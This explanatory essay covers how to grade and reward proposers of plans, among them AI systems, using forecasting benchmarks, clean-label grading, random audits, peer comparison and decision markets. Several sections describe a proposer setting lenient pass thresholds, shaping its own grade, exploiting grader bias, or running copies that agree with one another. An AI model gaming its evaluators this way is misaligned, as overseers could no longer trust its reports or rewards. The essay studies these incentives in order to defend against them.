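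All of the ideas concerned prompting techniques, and the AI system is now old. Researchers also spent longer on the human ideas, 113 hours compared with 94, although reviewers found both groups' work equally faithful to the original ideas. The final scores are still opinions, though they are based on real results.

### Predicting which ideas will work

Carrying out those 43 ideas took more than 4,400 hours, so a judge who could predict the results would be valuable. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked experts and AI systems which of two methods had performed better on a set of benchmarks. On 45 pairs from language research, the majority vote of five experts was right 22 times (48.9%), which is about chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that had trained on 6,000 older pairs and could search for papers was right 29 times (64.4%).

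The trained system chose correctly on 77% of the 1,585 pairs in the full test set, and on 63.6% of comparisons between unpublished ideas that researchers had already tested. Leading models without the training did no better than chance. The system resisted some obvious tricks, such as adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea, but nobody had trained a proposer to fool it. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies similar training to much smaller models, using 11,488 pairs labeled by benchmark results.

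*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested newer models and ran even the experiments they ranked last. Six models read seven recent papers, working either alone or as a team of copies. Each time, a model proposed five small experiments, forecast whether each would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked them. Other AI systems then attempted all 415 experiments. The models knew in advance that giving an experiment a low rank wouldn't keep it from being tested.

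AI judges rated 194 of the experiments as sound, valuable and new. The models' top choices matched the auditors' favorites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke found no evidence that these choices were better than the experiments the models had written down first. The forecasts were more accurate than a base rate, but not measurably more so than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the descriptions of the experiments. If that holds more widely, an approver loses little by getting forecasts from a model that didn't write the plan.

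Kanke's results also show why a proposer shouldn't set its own pass mark. Four groups of experiments tested the same question, and reviewers thought all four results supported the idea. Three groups required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which usually set stricter tests, passed in 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Rewarding passes would encourage low thresholds. So would the quadratic score, because an easy test has a predictable result.

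Models do better when they can learn from each result before choosing the next experiment. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight AI research tasks, which a fixed coding agent then ran. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). But these tasks gave quick, checkable feedback, unlike a two-year hospital plan.

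When no result is available, a panel has to rely on judgment. A panel that meets a year later knows how bad the winter was and how many surgeons left, which helps, but it still has to imagine how plan B would have worked. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals for which experienced researchers had stated a clear preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, while other researchers would agree an estimated 77% of the time.

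Agreement among the researchers who judged the proposals rose from 53% to 68% after they discussed their differences in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only strongly held ratings. Some of the original disagreement came from misread proposals. A hospital panel could use the same procedure, but agreement doesn't make the judges right, and nobody carried out these proposals to check.

### Keeping the proposer away from its grader

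A panel's later judgment is a poor basis for rewarding a proposer if the proposer can influence it, for example by recommending in its report how the hospital should measure success.

Della Penna turns the rule that advisers shouldn't shape their own grades into a procedure. For the hospital, it would be:

1. The hospital turns each report into a fixed record of its claims, forecasts, assumptions and sources. People can still read the persuasive language, but it doesn't count as evidence.
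2. The hospital uses all the records to choose a plan, and writes down its decision.
3. Later, someone produces a label for each proposer, such as a pilot result or a panel's verdict. They can use the decision record, outside data and other proposers' evidence, but not the report that the label will grade.
4. The hospital compares the fixed record with the label and pays the proposer.

The panel still needs to know what plan B was, and should get a neutral description from the hospital, not the proposer's summary. Separate prompts for the decision and the grading aren't enough. Della Penna warns that two prompts to one model can share biases, and that AI judges favor text they recognize as their own.

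Some influence will usually remain. Whether it matters depends on four quantities:

- The honest margin, *m*, is the least that a false report would cost the proposer under a clean label, one made without using its report.
- The outside interest, *D*, is the most that the proposer could gain, apart from its score, by changing the decision with a false report.
- The label sensitivity, *L*, is how much the payment can vary with the label. It is at most the gap between the highest and lowest payments.
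- The leakage, ε, is the largest difference between the probability of any grade, or set of grades, under the actual grading and under clean grading.

If the probabilities of the grades shift by ε, the expected payment changes by at most *L*ε. Leakage can therefore reduce the payment for an honest report by *L*ε and increase the payment for a false one by *L*ε. Together, these reduce the honest margin by up to 2*L*ε. The false report may also earn the proposer *D* from outside, so honesty is still best if

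*m* > *D* + 2*L*ε.

Suppose a proposer says which plan is better and receives a reward of 10 if a later panel agrees, and nothing otherwise. A clean panel would agree with an honest answer 60% of the time and with a false one 40% of the time. The expected reward is then 6 for an honest answer and 4 for a false one, so the honest margin is 2. The label sensitivity is 10. The proposer would also gain 1 from an outside source if a false answer got plan B adopted.

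| Leakage | Least an honest answer can expect | Most a false answer can expect, with the outside gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.04 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 0.06 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.12 | 4.8 | 6.2 |

Honesty is guaranteed to be best only while leakage is below 0.05. Della Penna proves that no multiple smaller than two would be safe in general. Half of the loss comes from a report changing its own grade, and half from a grader bias that the proposer can exploit. For example, if everyone knows the panel favors expensive plans, a proposer can benefit from that bias even if the panel never sees its report.

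The condition is less useful for forecasts on a continuous scale. Under the quadratic score, a forecast that is wrong by *x* loses only 2*x*², so small lies barely lower the score. That score has a label sensitivity of 2, so the condition rules out only lies for which 2*x*² is greater than *D* + 4ε. With no outside interest and a leakage of 0.02, a proposer might still gain by changing its forecast by as much as 0.2.

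### Higher payments and random audits

The hospital can overcome an outside interest by paying more. If it multiplies every payment by *c*, the honest margin and the label sensitivity both grow by the same factor, but the outside interest stays the same. The condition becomes

*c*(*m* − 2*L*ε) > *D*.

With a leakage of 0.06, the part in brackets is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, so any prize above 12.5 makes honesty the best strategy again. With a leakage of 0.12, it is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, so no prize is large enough, and in the worst case a larger prize only makes it more profitable to exploit the grader. The hospital has to reduce leakage below 0.1 before a larger prize can help. A larger prize also fails if the outside interest grows with it, as it might for a vendor whose contract grows with the hospital's budget. The hospital would then have to compensate the vendor for that interest some other way.

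Random audits reduce the leakage itself. Suppose that the hospital commissions a clean but expensive review with probability *r*, and otherwise uses its ordinary panel. Leakage then falls to (1 − *r*)ε. If the panel's leakage is 0.12, the hospital has to audit more than

1 − (*m* − *D*)/(2*L*ε) = 1 − 1/2.4 ≈ 58%

of cases. Higher payments help once there are audits. With a prize of 100 instead of 10, auditing 21% of cases is enough, although no prize can bring the figure below about 17%. Auditing less than the required share gives no guarantee of honesty.

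The proposer must not be able to predict or influence which cases the hospital will audit. Otherwise it could lie only in the cases that won't be audited. The hospital should commit to the audit rate in advance and choose cases by a random draw that the report can't affect. It should also be careful about fining a proposer whenever the review and the panel disagree, since two honest gradings can differ by chance.

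To set the audit rate, the hospital needs to know how much leakage there is. It can change the proposer's report, keep everything else the same, and see whether the grades change. Della Penna points out that this test can reveal leakage but can't prove it is small. A firm limit has to come from the design of the grading. For example, the hospital could add enough random noise to the grades that no report can change any grade's probability by more than about 5%. The noise limits the report's influence, but it doesn't remove a fixed bias, and it also reduces the honest margin.

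### Proxies and peers

The hospital can also grade a rejected plan without anyone carrying it out. In *Decision Markets Implementations* (Wang, 2023), proposers predict a proxy, which is information the approver already holds that correlates with a plan's outcome. Their pay then doesn't depend on which plan the approver chooses. In Wang's simulations, this worked as well as a statistical model with access to all the proposers' information.

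Suppose the hospital has run a small test of plan B and kept the result secret. The proposer forecasts the chance that the test succeeded. If the hospital knows how often such tests are wrong, it can infer the proposer's belief about plan B from the forecast, much as it corrects a simulator's results. But the proposer gets no reward for knowing anything the test couldn't detect, such as harm in the second year.

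A poor proxy can reward the wrong kind of plan. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) graded research ideas by whether later papers pursued them. Small Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1, but their ideas were broader. Li and colleagues couldn't tell how much this breadth contributed to the higher scores, but rewarding a proposer on such a measure would encourage vagueness. *TastyBench* uses how quickly a paper gathers citations as its measure. Leading models predicted this badly, and the benchmark's creators suspect that the measure is flawed.

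Other proposers' reports can also serve as the label. Suppose that 21 proposers each have independent evidence about which plan is better, that each is right 70% of the time, and that the hospital follows the majority. If the hospital pays everyone according to its decision and the result, one false report can change the payments only when the other 20 are evenly split, which happens about 3% of the time. Honesty therefore raises a proposer's expected payment by at most about 3% of the gap between the highest and lowest payments. Della Penna shows that paying each proposer for matching the majority of the others gives a much stronger incentive to be honest. In this example, honesty would raise the expected payment by about 37% of that gap.

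Peer comparison rewards agreement even when the peers are wrong. If the other 20 proposers always name plan A, the last one scores best by naming it too, whatever its evidence. Copies of one model are again a problem, and a company that enters several proposers under different names can arrange for them to agree. The hospital therefore needs to know who controls each proposer and should choose the peers itself.

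## Letting a market choose the plan

The hospital can let the proposers and anyone else bet on the plans, then adopt the plan with the highest price, instead of grading the proposers itself. Robin Hanson's early essay *Policy Markets* illustrates the idea with two markets on whether the United States will go to war. One cancels all bets unless Clinton wins the election, and the other cancels them if he does. The difference between the two prices estimates whether war is more likely under Clinton. Hanson's *Decision Markets* (1999) presents markets like these as a way to reinvent the policy-advice industry.

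Ordinary betting markets reveal such differences only by luck. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) describes the day a scandal hit Graham Platner, a candidate in Maine's Democratic primary. The market's estimate of the chance that he would drop out rose from 9% to 96%, and that of the Democrats winning the election rose from 54% to 63%. If the scandal affected the Democrats' chances only by making him more likely to drop out, Platner was lowering his party's chance of winning by about 9/0.87 ≈ 10 percentage points. Two markets with canceled bets could have provided that estimate before the scandal, when it would have been more useful.

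Futarchy goes further by using market prices to choose policies. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2000) proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare. Traders then bet on future welfare in two markets for each proposed policy. Bets in the first count only if the government adopts the policy, and bets in the second count only if it doesn't. If the first market's price is clearly higher, the policy becomes law. Hanson told the Clearer Thinking podcast that democracy combines people's values with their information, and that he wants to replace only the part that handles information. In *Futarchy*, he argues that betting handles information well because people who know they aren't experts stay out, and people who wrongly think they are experts lose their money and leave.

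### One decision from start to finish

At the hospital, a decision market could work like this:

1. The board votes on a goal, which is to clear the backlog within a year, and names an auditor to check the result.
2. Proposers submit plans. The hospital rejects any that break its rules and opens a market on each of the others.
3. People trade contracts that pay 1 if the hospital adopts the plan and the backlog clears. Both plans' contracts start at 0.4, then A rises to 0.5 and B falls to 0.25.
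4. On a date announced in advance, the hospital compares the prices, adopts plan A and cancels all bets on plan B.
5. A year later, the auditor reports the result and the hospital pays whoever holds contracts on plan A.

The year's wait lowers the price. If a savings account pays 4%, nobody gains by paying more than 0.48 for a contract that will be worth 0.50 on average in a year. Hanson's futarchy avoids this by having people trade with an asset that earns a return, such as a stock fund, instead of cash.

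### What a proposer earns by trading on its own plan

Suppose the hospital runs an automated market maker, a program that will always trade, and the price rises by 0.01 for every 10 contracts bought. Plan A's proposer knows its plan has a 0.5 chance of success. It can buy 100 contracts while the price rises from 0.4 to 0.5, paying a total of 45 for contracts worth 50. If the hospital adopts the plan, the proposer expects to make 5.

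If traders had already priced the plan at 0.5, the proposer would have made nothing. A proposer with an obviously excellent plan therefore earns less than one with a decent plan that people underrate. The hospital would need a separate prize to reward proposers for the quality of their plans.

The trading profit also gives the proposer a reason to keep its plan's best features secret until it has bought its contracts. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, points out that proposers of bad plans can then be vague too. It considers an organization that adopts a proposal if traders expect adoption to raise its token price by at least 2%. A skeptic thinks a vague proposal is 60% likely to be bad. Selling a million tokens, on condition that the proposal passes, would earn the skeptic $26,000 if the proposal is bad and lose $60,000 if it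 is good. On average the sale would lose $8,400, so the skeptic doesn't sell and the price stays too high.

### Bidding the price up

Plan B's proposer could buy contracts on B until B's price is higher than A's. If nobody else trades, it must buy 260 contracts to raise B's price from 0.25 to 0.51, and it expects to lose about 34 on them. If the hospital pays a fee of 1,000 for the winning plan, the fee far exceeds that loss.

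Hanson replies that a manipulator attracts informed traders. They expect to gain 0.26 on each contract they sell at 0.51, because it is worth only 0.25. The proposer has to buy everything they sell or let the price fall, and once it has bought about 3,700 contracts from them, its losses exceed the fee. The more money a manipulator has, the more others can profit from studying plan B and betting against it.

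This argument is weaker for decision markets than for ordinary betting markets. If informed traders push B's price back below A's, the last-trader problem described earlier means that they earn nothing and the manipulator gets its money back, so a failed attempt costs it almost nothing. Informed traders profit only if the manipulation works.

The gatekeeper post describes a consulting company that asks an organization for $1 million for work nobody needs. The organization's tokens would be worth 0.98 if the proposal passed and 1.00 if it failed. To get it passed, the company must hold the price at 1.02, overpaying by 0.04 per token. The company still profits unless other people sell it more than 25 million tokens. Many holders who dislike the proposal won't sell, because they want to keep their stake in the organization even if it passes. Letting outsiders bet against the proposal would help,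 though they would bear the risk of being wrong.

A commenter on the post argues that holders would sell anyway. If a wasteful proposal can pass, others probably will too, so holders might discount the tokens by 5 to 10% rather than 1 or 2%. The post's author replies that this depends on one approval predicting the next one well, and that many holders would still rather keep their tokens than sell.

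### Experiments on manipulation

The largest test used ordinary prediction markets. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi randomly divided 817 markets on the Manifold website into three groups. They raised the price by 5 percentage points in one group, lowered it by 5 points in another, and left the third alone. The gap between the raised and lowered prices started at 10 points and was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

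Markets with above-average trading volume reversed more of the change in a week, 31% compared with 19% for the others. Markets on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, reversed 47%, compared with 23% for the rest, though that difference was only weakly significant. A trader who can check a second estimate is less likely to mistake a manipulator's purchase for news.

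Earlier work had suggested that manipulation fades quickly. In a racetrack experiment that Rasooly and Rozzi describe, the effect of large random bets seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. But racetrack bettors were very experienced with similar races, while the average Manifold market had only 27 traders, playing mostly for points they could turn into charitable donations. Rasooly and Rozzi got broadly similar results in a follow-up on markets whose currency could be exchanged for dollars.

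For the hospital, a lasting distortion of this size matters only when the plans are close. If someone raised one plan's price by 5 points and lowered the other's by 5, the gap would still be off by about 7.5 points a week later. This could reverse a choice between plans with chances of 0.50 and 0.45, but not between 0.50 and 0.25. Rasooly and Rozzi didn't test larger pushes, which they suspect would look less plausible and fade faster. Manipulation could last longer in a decision market, where traders have less incentive to correct prices.

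A manipulator that trades just before the decision only needs to move the price briefly. The hospital can make this harder by using the average price over a set period.

### Who may submit a proposal

In Hanson's futarchy, a proposal must pass some qualification tests and go through an agenda process before traders bet on it. The gatekeeper post argues that this screening is necessary because some harmful proposals would win even if prices were accurate.

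In one example, a company that provides trading services asks an organization for a $500,000 grant to continue work worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw its services if the proposal fails. The threat lowers the value of the organization's tokens after a rejection from 1.00 to 0.965, so the proposal needs a price above about 0.984 to pass. The tokens would be worth 0.99 if the organization paid, so the proposal passes without any manipulation. A software vendor could do the same by threatening to shut down the hospital's scheduling system. The hospital would do better with a policy of refusing such threats, but it can't follow that policy if it lets a market compare plans one decision at a time.

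Another proposer might promise useful work but keep the right not to do it. If few people bet against the proposal, holding the price up costs less than doing the work, so the proposer takes the payment and does nothing. The hospital can respond by accepting only plans with enforceable commitments. But whoever screens the plans can block rivals and approve their own, so the hospital has to trust them.

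### When adoption is itself news

The price of a contract on plan A should equal the chance that the plan succeeds given that the hospital adopts it, which statisticians write as P(success | A). But the hospital wants to know the chance that the plan would succeed if it chose plan A, whatever its reasons, which is written as P(success | do(A)). The two chances differ when adopting the plan would reveal something else about the situation.

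*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), by the LessWrong user Anders_H, is an early general statement of the problem. It describes a hypothetical market on whether North Korea will attack the United States if Clinton is elected president, and if Bush is. Of seven equally likely states of the world, Clinton wins in three and Bush in four, and one attack occurs in each group. Market prices would therefore imply a 1/3 chance of an attack under Clinton and 1/4 under Bush. But Anders_H stipulates that the choice of president doesn't affect the risk, so the true chance is 2/7 under either. The prices differ because Kim Jong-un's survival in power affects both the election and the risk of attack.

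One commenter noticed that the problem disappears if traders know Kim's fate before the election. The chance of attack is then one half under either candidate if Kim is still in power, and zero if he isn't. Anders_H replied that the problem arises when traders set prices before they learn something that will affect both the decision and the outcome.

In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld described the same problem in terms of decision theory. He argued that futarchy follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the option that would be the best news to learn you had chosen, while causal decision theory recommends the option that would have the best effects.

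In 2022, Dynomight pointed to a Manifold market that put the chance of a nuclear launch at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, while related markets implied 5.4% if it didn't. The gap could exist because a no-fly zone could lead to war, but also because declaring one could reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks.

### Dynomight's coins

Hanson's supporters answered that the problem would go away if the market made the decision itself. In 2025, Dynomight responded with a thought experiment about two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance), but nobody knows which. People trade contracts on each coin that pay 1 if it lands heads. When trading closes, the organizer flips the coin with the higher price and cancels all bets on the other.

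Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but traders should pay more for B because refunds remove most of the risk of buying it. If someone discovers that B always lands tails, its price will fall and its buyers will get refunds. If someone discovers that B always lands heads, its buyers will win.

*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter, describes what happened when the user Bolton Bailey ran this market. Bailey arranged to reveal the truth about coin B a day before trading closed. Before then, traders bid B up to about 90%, well above A. Adding separate markets on the two coins didn't close the gap.

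Dynomight also showed that changing the payments can't fix this. Suppose a payment can depend in any way on what a trader paid, the final price and the outcome, except that the trader gets a refund if the final price is below some threshold. Consider two traders who both think plan B's price has an even chance of finishing above the threshold, and that B has a 0.6 chance of success if it does. If the price finishes below, one trader thinks B's chance of success is 0.1 and the other thinks it is 0.5. Their overall estimates of B's chance of success are therefore 0.35 and 0.55. But they disagree only about cases where they get refunds, so every possible bet has the same expected value to both.

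The proof shows that a trader who expects the final price to reflect new information won't bid their current belief. But the final prices may still rank the plans correctly. In Bailey's market, for example, the distortion was gone by the close.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson had named this problem "decision selection bias" and was discussing it in talks by 1999. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he agrees that the coin prices are badly biased. But he argues that the bias occurs only if new information arrives after traders set prices and someone then uses that information to decide. If the hospital announces the decision time in advance and uses the prices from just before it, no information can arrive between those prices and the decision.

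In Dynomight's second version of the coin market, the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30 each day. Drawing a 1 ends trading immediately, and drawing a 2 reveals coin B's type. Traders can't tell whether the decision or the information will come first, so B can be overpriced when the organizer chooses.

The hospital could face the same problem. Suppose plan B's chance of success is 0.4 because it is certain to work if a particular surgeon accepts a job and certain to fail if she doesn't. Plan A still has a 0.5 chance. Let *r* be the chance that the hospital has to decide before she answers. If it adopts B whenever it has to decide early, and otherwise only if she accepts, a contract on B is worth

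0.4/(*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*)).

| Chance of deciding before she answers | Price of plan B | Hospital's average loss from choosing B too early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 1 |

In the first two rows, the formula gives less than 0.5. But if B's price stayed below A's, the hospital would adopt B only after good news, so B's contract would be worth 1. Traders therefore bid B's price up until it equals A's, and the hospital picks B in some of its early decisions.

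The average loss is at most about 6.7, compared with plan A's expected value of 50. The price is furthest from 0.4 when the hospital will probably hear from the surgeon before it decides, and in that case the high price does little damage. The larger danger is that the hospital misunderstands the price. If it saw B priced at 0.87 and adopted B immediately, it would lose 10 on average.

Hanson handles uncertain timing by making waiting one of the options. At each date when the hospital might decide, it would open markets on adopting A, adopting B and waiting. If it then waited, it would do so because traders thought waiting was worthwhile, and the price of B would reflect what traders expected from adopting B now.

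A proposer could create this bias deliberately. A commenter on Overcoming Bias suggested that an attacker could choose a plan with a lot of uncertainty, or announce that important information will come out during trading. The gatekeeper post describes a $600,000 marketing campaign that is worth $1.2 million if it includes a deal with a major exchange and $100,000 if it doesn't. With a 20% chance of getting the deal, the campaign loses $280,000 on average. But traders expect the proposal to pass mainly if the deal comes through, so they may bid its price high enough for it to pass before anyone knows whether it will. The hospital can require proposers to disclose or settle such details before trading starts.

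### When the hospital knows more than the traders

The error can be much larger if the hospital's managers treat prices only as advice and know things that the traders don't. Suppose either plan would succeed 60% of the time with extra government funding and 20% without it. The managers will learn privately whether they have the funding, and everyone expects them to choose plan A if they have it and plan B if they don't. Traders will price A at 0.6 and B at 0.2, even though the plans are equally good. A could even be slightly worse than B and still have a much higher price.

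Hanson's post *Decision Selection Bias*, on Overcoming Bias, gives a similar example in which prices favor keeping a chief executive whom the company would do better to dismiss. He designed it as a worst case and argues that other plausible patterns of information rarely reverse the ranking. His evidence is a set of hypothetical cases, so it doesn't show how often real managers have such information.

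His main solution is to let the market decide, or to let managers and their staff trade so that prices reflect what they know. If traders learned that the hospital had its funding, they would price both plans at 0.6. But a manager who has bet on a plan may then have a reason to adopt it, so the hospital would need to separate the people who trade from the people who decide.

Random decisions also help, because a plan chosen by lottery reveals nothing about the chooser. Adopting bad plans at random is harmful, so Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the changes the market would have approved. That should make the prices for rejection more accurate, though prices for adoption could still be biased. One commenter asked whether traders would need to bet specifically on random rejections. They would if the decision is still in doubt, because most rejections would then be for ordinary reasons.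 If approval is almost certain, any rejection is probably random, so the ordinary price for rejection is enough.

The reply *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes the much smaller lottery described earlier, in which bets count only when chance makes the decision. It adds that real decisions are already partly unpredictable, so ordinary prices contain some causal information. The post estimates that when President Trump announced tariffs, markets fell only about a tenth as much as they would have if traders had expected the tariffs to stay. Traders expected the government to react to the fall but weren't certain it would.

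The lottery works only for people who agree to use it. A commenter noted that someone who wants to know what would happen if Apple sued them can't make Apple decide by lottery whether to sue.

### The charge that futarchy is parasitic

In January 2026, a critic argued on LessWrong that letting the market decide doesn't solve the problem, because traders can create the misleading pattern themselves. The critic called futarchy parasitic on the organizations it governs, since traders profit while bad policies harm the organization.

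The main example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars. The statue would do slightly more harm than good. But if traders believe that the market approves such extravagance mainly when the economy is strong, approval becomes a sign of good times. Suppose that good and bad times are equally likely, that national welfare is 50 points higher in good times, and that the statue lowers it by 2 points either way. If traders expect approval in 80% of good times and 20% of bad times, the difference between the two prices will be

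50 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 2 = 28

in the statue's favor. A useful economic rescue package could fail for the opposite reason, because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming.

Someone who thinks the statue is harmful can't profit from a small bet against it, because the prices are accurate for the conditions under which the market would approve or reject it. The critic concludes that such beliefs could last indefinitely and would be strongest when people are unsure about the economy and most need a market's help.

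But the argument works only if approval reveals something about the economy that traders don't already know. Just before the close, they can see the prices that will determine the decision. If no news has arrived, rejecting the statue then would not be a sign of a bad economy. A trader with enough money could expect to profit by buying the underpriced contracts on rejection until the market rejected the statue. Traders could still believe that rejection signals a bad economy if they can't tell whether a late bid reflects bad economic news, or if nobody has enough money to change the decision. So the example shows how a market could go wrong, but not that it usually would.

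The critic also argues that lotteries don't help. If the market makes 95% of decisions, a coin toss makes the rest, and all bets count equally, the statue's apparent advantage falls only from 28 to 26.5. This is a good objection to an unweighted lottery, but it doesn't apply to Chen and colleagues' weighted lottery, because the weighting removes the link between adoption and the economy as long as the final draw is random.

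The critic has a more serious objection to lotteries in which only randomly decided bets count. Suppose a vendor wants a contract from the hospital. The hospital holds a lottery in 1% of cases, which has an even chance of choosing the vendor, and otherwise follows the higher price 80% of the time. The vendor wins the contract through the market 79.2% of the time but loses its bets only when the lottery chooses it, which happens 0.5% of the time. It could stake 158 times the contract's value on a false price and still break even.

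Honest traders could raise their stakes too, but the earlier objection that their money would sit idle still applies. In reply, a commenter suggested letting traders post collateral that exists only if the lottery happens. If the lottery has a 0.5% chance of happening, a dollar of this collateral would cost about half a cent, so opposing the vendor would be cheaper.

### AI systems as traders

This dispute has mostly concerned human traders. Besides making lotteries more practical, AI systems that can study plans with little effort could trade more actively. Rasooly and Rozzi's results suggest that more active trading would undo manipulation faster.

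But copies of one model would all react the same way to a manipulator's purchases. They might also share an assumption about what adopting a plan reveals, which could keep the bronze bull overpriced. The hospital would therefore want traders built on different models, with access to evidence that didn't come from the market price.

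## Decision markets in use

In October 2026, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 organizations, an average of about $2.3 million, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*. All 22 are decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which hold their money in software on a blockchain and issue tokens that trade much like shares.

MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, uses these markets to govern itself and runs them for projects that raise money through it. An earlier report, Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy*, found only $2.26 million of trading since MetaDAO's relaunch in May 2024, with an average trade of about $219. Growth since then has been uneven, with revenue of $2.52 million in the last quarter of 2025 and $556,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*.

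### How MetaDAO passes or fails a proposal

A proposer supplies tokens and dollars so that trading can start. MetaDAO opens two markets in the organization's token, which run for three days by default. Trades in the PASS market count only if the proposal passes, and those in the FAIL market only if it fails. The software averages each market's price over time and passes the proposal if the PASS average exceeds the FAIL average by a set percentage.

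Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives the example of a proposal to cut an organization's payouts by 70%, with a threshold of 3%. If the FAIL price averaged $1.00, the PASS price would have to average more than $1.03 for the proposal to pass. Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview* adds that the price entering the average can move only by a limited amount, which makes a single large purchase at the end less useful.

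Trades in this system settle in tokens, which are worth whatever other traders will pay for them, and nobody measures a result. The token price is convenient because it already exists, changes by the minute and matters to token holders. But it is a forecast of the organization's future, not a realized outcome, and the hospital has no comparable price.

### An attempted theft

On July 31, 2026, someone submitted a proposal to Umbra, a privacy project that had raised money through MetaDAO. It would have sent $1.57 million, almost the whole treasury, to the proposer's own wallet. According to Blockworks' *The Market Said No*, the attacker raised the PASS price with many small purchases, then lowered the FAIL price to $0.26 by selling $103,600 worth of tokens in that market. Later, someone sold $86,000 worth in the PASS market, and 67 more trades over eight minutes took the PASS price back under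 the FAIL price. The proposal failed, with PASS 17% below FAIL. The attacker had used about $135,000 and got none of the treasury.

When the proposal failed, the software reversed every PASS trade, including the $86,000 sale that helped to defeat it, so only people who had bought cheap tokens in the FAIL market made money. This only partly supports the argument, made by both Hanson and Blockworks, that manipulation rewards the people who trade against it. The FAIL buyers also had a reason to sell in the PASS market, since their purchases would count only if the proposal failed. The attacker created this reward for the defenders by pushing the FAIL price down, and an attacker who only raised the PASS price would not create it.

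The proposal was also easy to judge, since any trader could see that an empty treasury would make the token less valuable. In an earlier case, Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* reports that a buyer spent $250,000 in a failed attempt to push through a purchase of $50,000 worth of MetaDAO's tokens below the market price. In October 2025, the market rejected a sale of $6 million worth of tokens to two investment firms at a discount of about 30%, according to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*. In both cases, traders could compare the offer with a known price.

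Ordinary token voting has failed an equally easy test. Blockworks reports that an attacker bought about $4.4 million of BonkDAO's tokens, met the 1% turnout requirement, approved their own proposal and took an estimated $20 million. This comparison covers only one attack on each system, but it suggests that a market can resist plain theft when few people vote.

### Liquidating Ranger Finance

A second MetaDAO decision is harder to judge. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down After Delayed Funding, Treasury Liquidation & Drift Exploit* reports that Ranger, a trading platform, raised $8 million in January 2026 by selling tokens at $0.80. The price soon fell below that. On March 3, token holders proposed to close the treasury and return the money. They accused the team of misstating its 2025 revenue and doubted that Ranger's users would stay. SolanaFloor reported at the time that the proposal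 passed after three days of trading and that MetaDAO withdrew $5.04 million for the holders.

Supporters saw this as protecting investors from a failing team. The founder of another project objected that MetaDAO had merely moved the risk of being cheated from investors to founders. By May, Ranger was shutting down and owed money to employees, contributors and suppliers. Its co-founder blamed the liquidation, along with delayed funding and a theft at a partner company.

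The market measured the token's price, which reflects cash returned to holders but not wages owed to staff. Pine Analytics' *The Bull Case for $META* observes that when a token trades below the value of the organization's assets, traders quickly push for a buyback, and that when it trades well above, they let the team spend freely. This gives a team a strong reason to keep its token price up. Holders might still have done better by letting Ranger continue, but once the proposal passed, the FAIL trades no longer counted and nobody could see how that would have turned out.

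### Optimism's grant contest

Optimism, which runs a group of linked blockchains called the Superchain, is one of the few organizations to have compared a market with human judges. In early 2025 it let a market and its Grants Council each choose five projects from the same list of 22. Each winner would receive 100,000 OP, Optimism's token, with no project paid twice. Optimism measured success by how much a project's "total value locked" (TVL) increased between March 20 and June 12. TVL is the dollar value of assets that people have deposited with the project, in this case on the Superchain.

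Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* counts 430 forecasters, who made 5,898 trades with play money, after removing 4,122 suspected bots. The suspected bots made up about nine-tenths of the accounts, which is a warning for anyone who plans to give each AI trader free starting money.

| Project | Market's rank | Market's forecast of TVL increase | Council's rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
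| Rocket Pool | 1 | $59 million | 2 |
| SuperForm | 2 | $48 million | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | 3 | $47 million | 6 |
| Avantis | 4 | $44 million | below 10 |
| Polynomial | 5 | $41.2 million | below 10 |
| Extra Finance | 7 | $39.7 million | 1 |
| Reservoir | 8 | $38.8 million | 5 |
| Gyroscope | 10 | $37.4 million | 4 |

The forecasts were far too high. Forecasts for the market's five winners totaled about $239 million, but a commenter on the findings put the actual gain at about $31 million. Rocket Pool, the market's first choice, gained nothing by the official measure.

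The market's picks still gained about $32.5 million more than the council's top five. Most of that came from Balancer & Beets, which had missed the council's top five by one point. The market's picks included the two best performers but also the worst project on either list, while the council's picks fell closer to the middle. The two lists differed by only three projects, so the result is weak evidence about which method is better.

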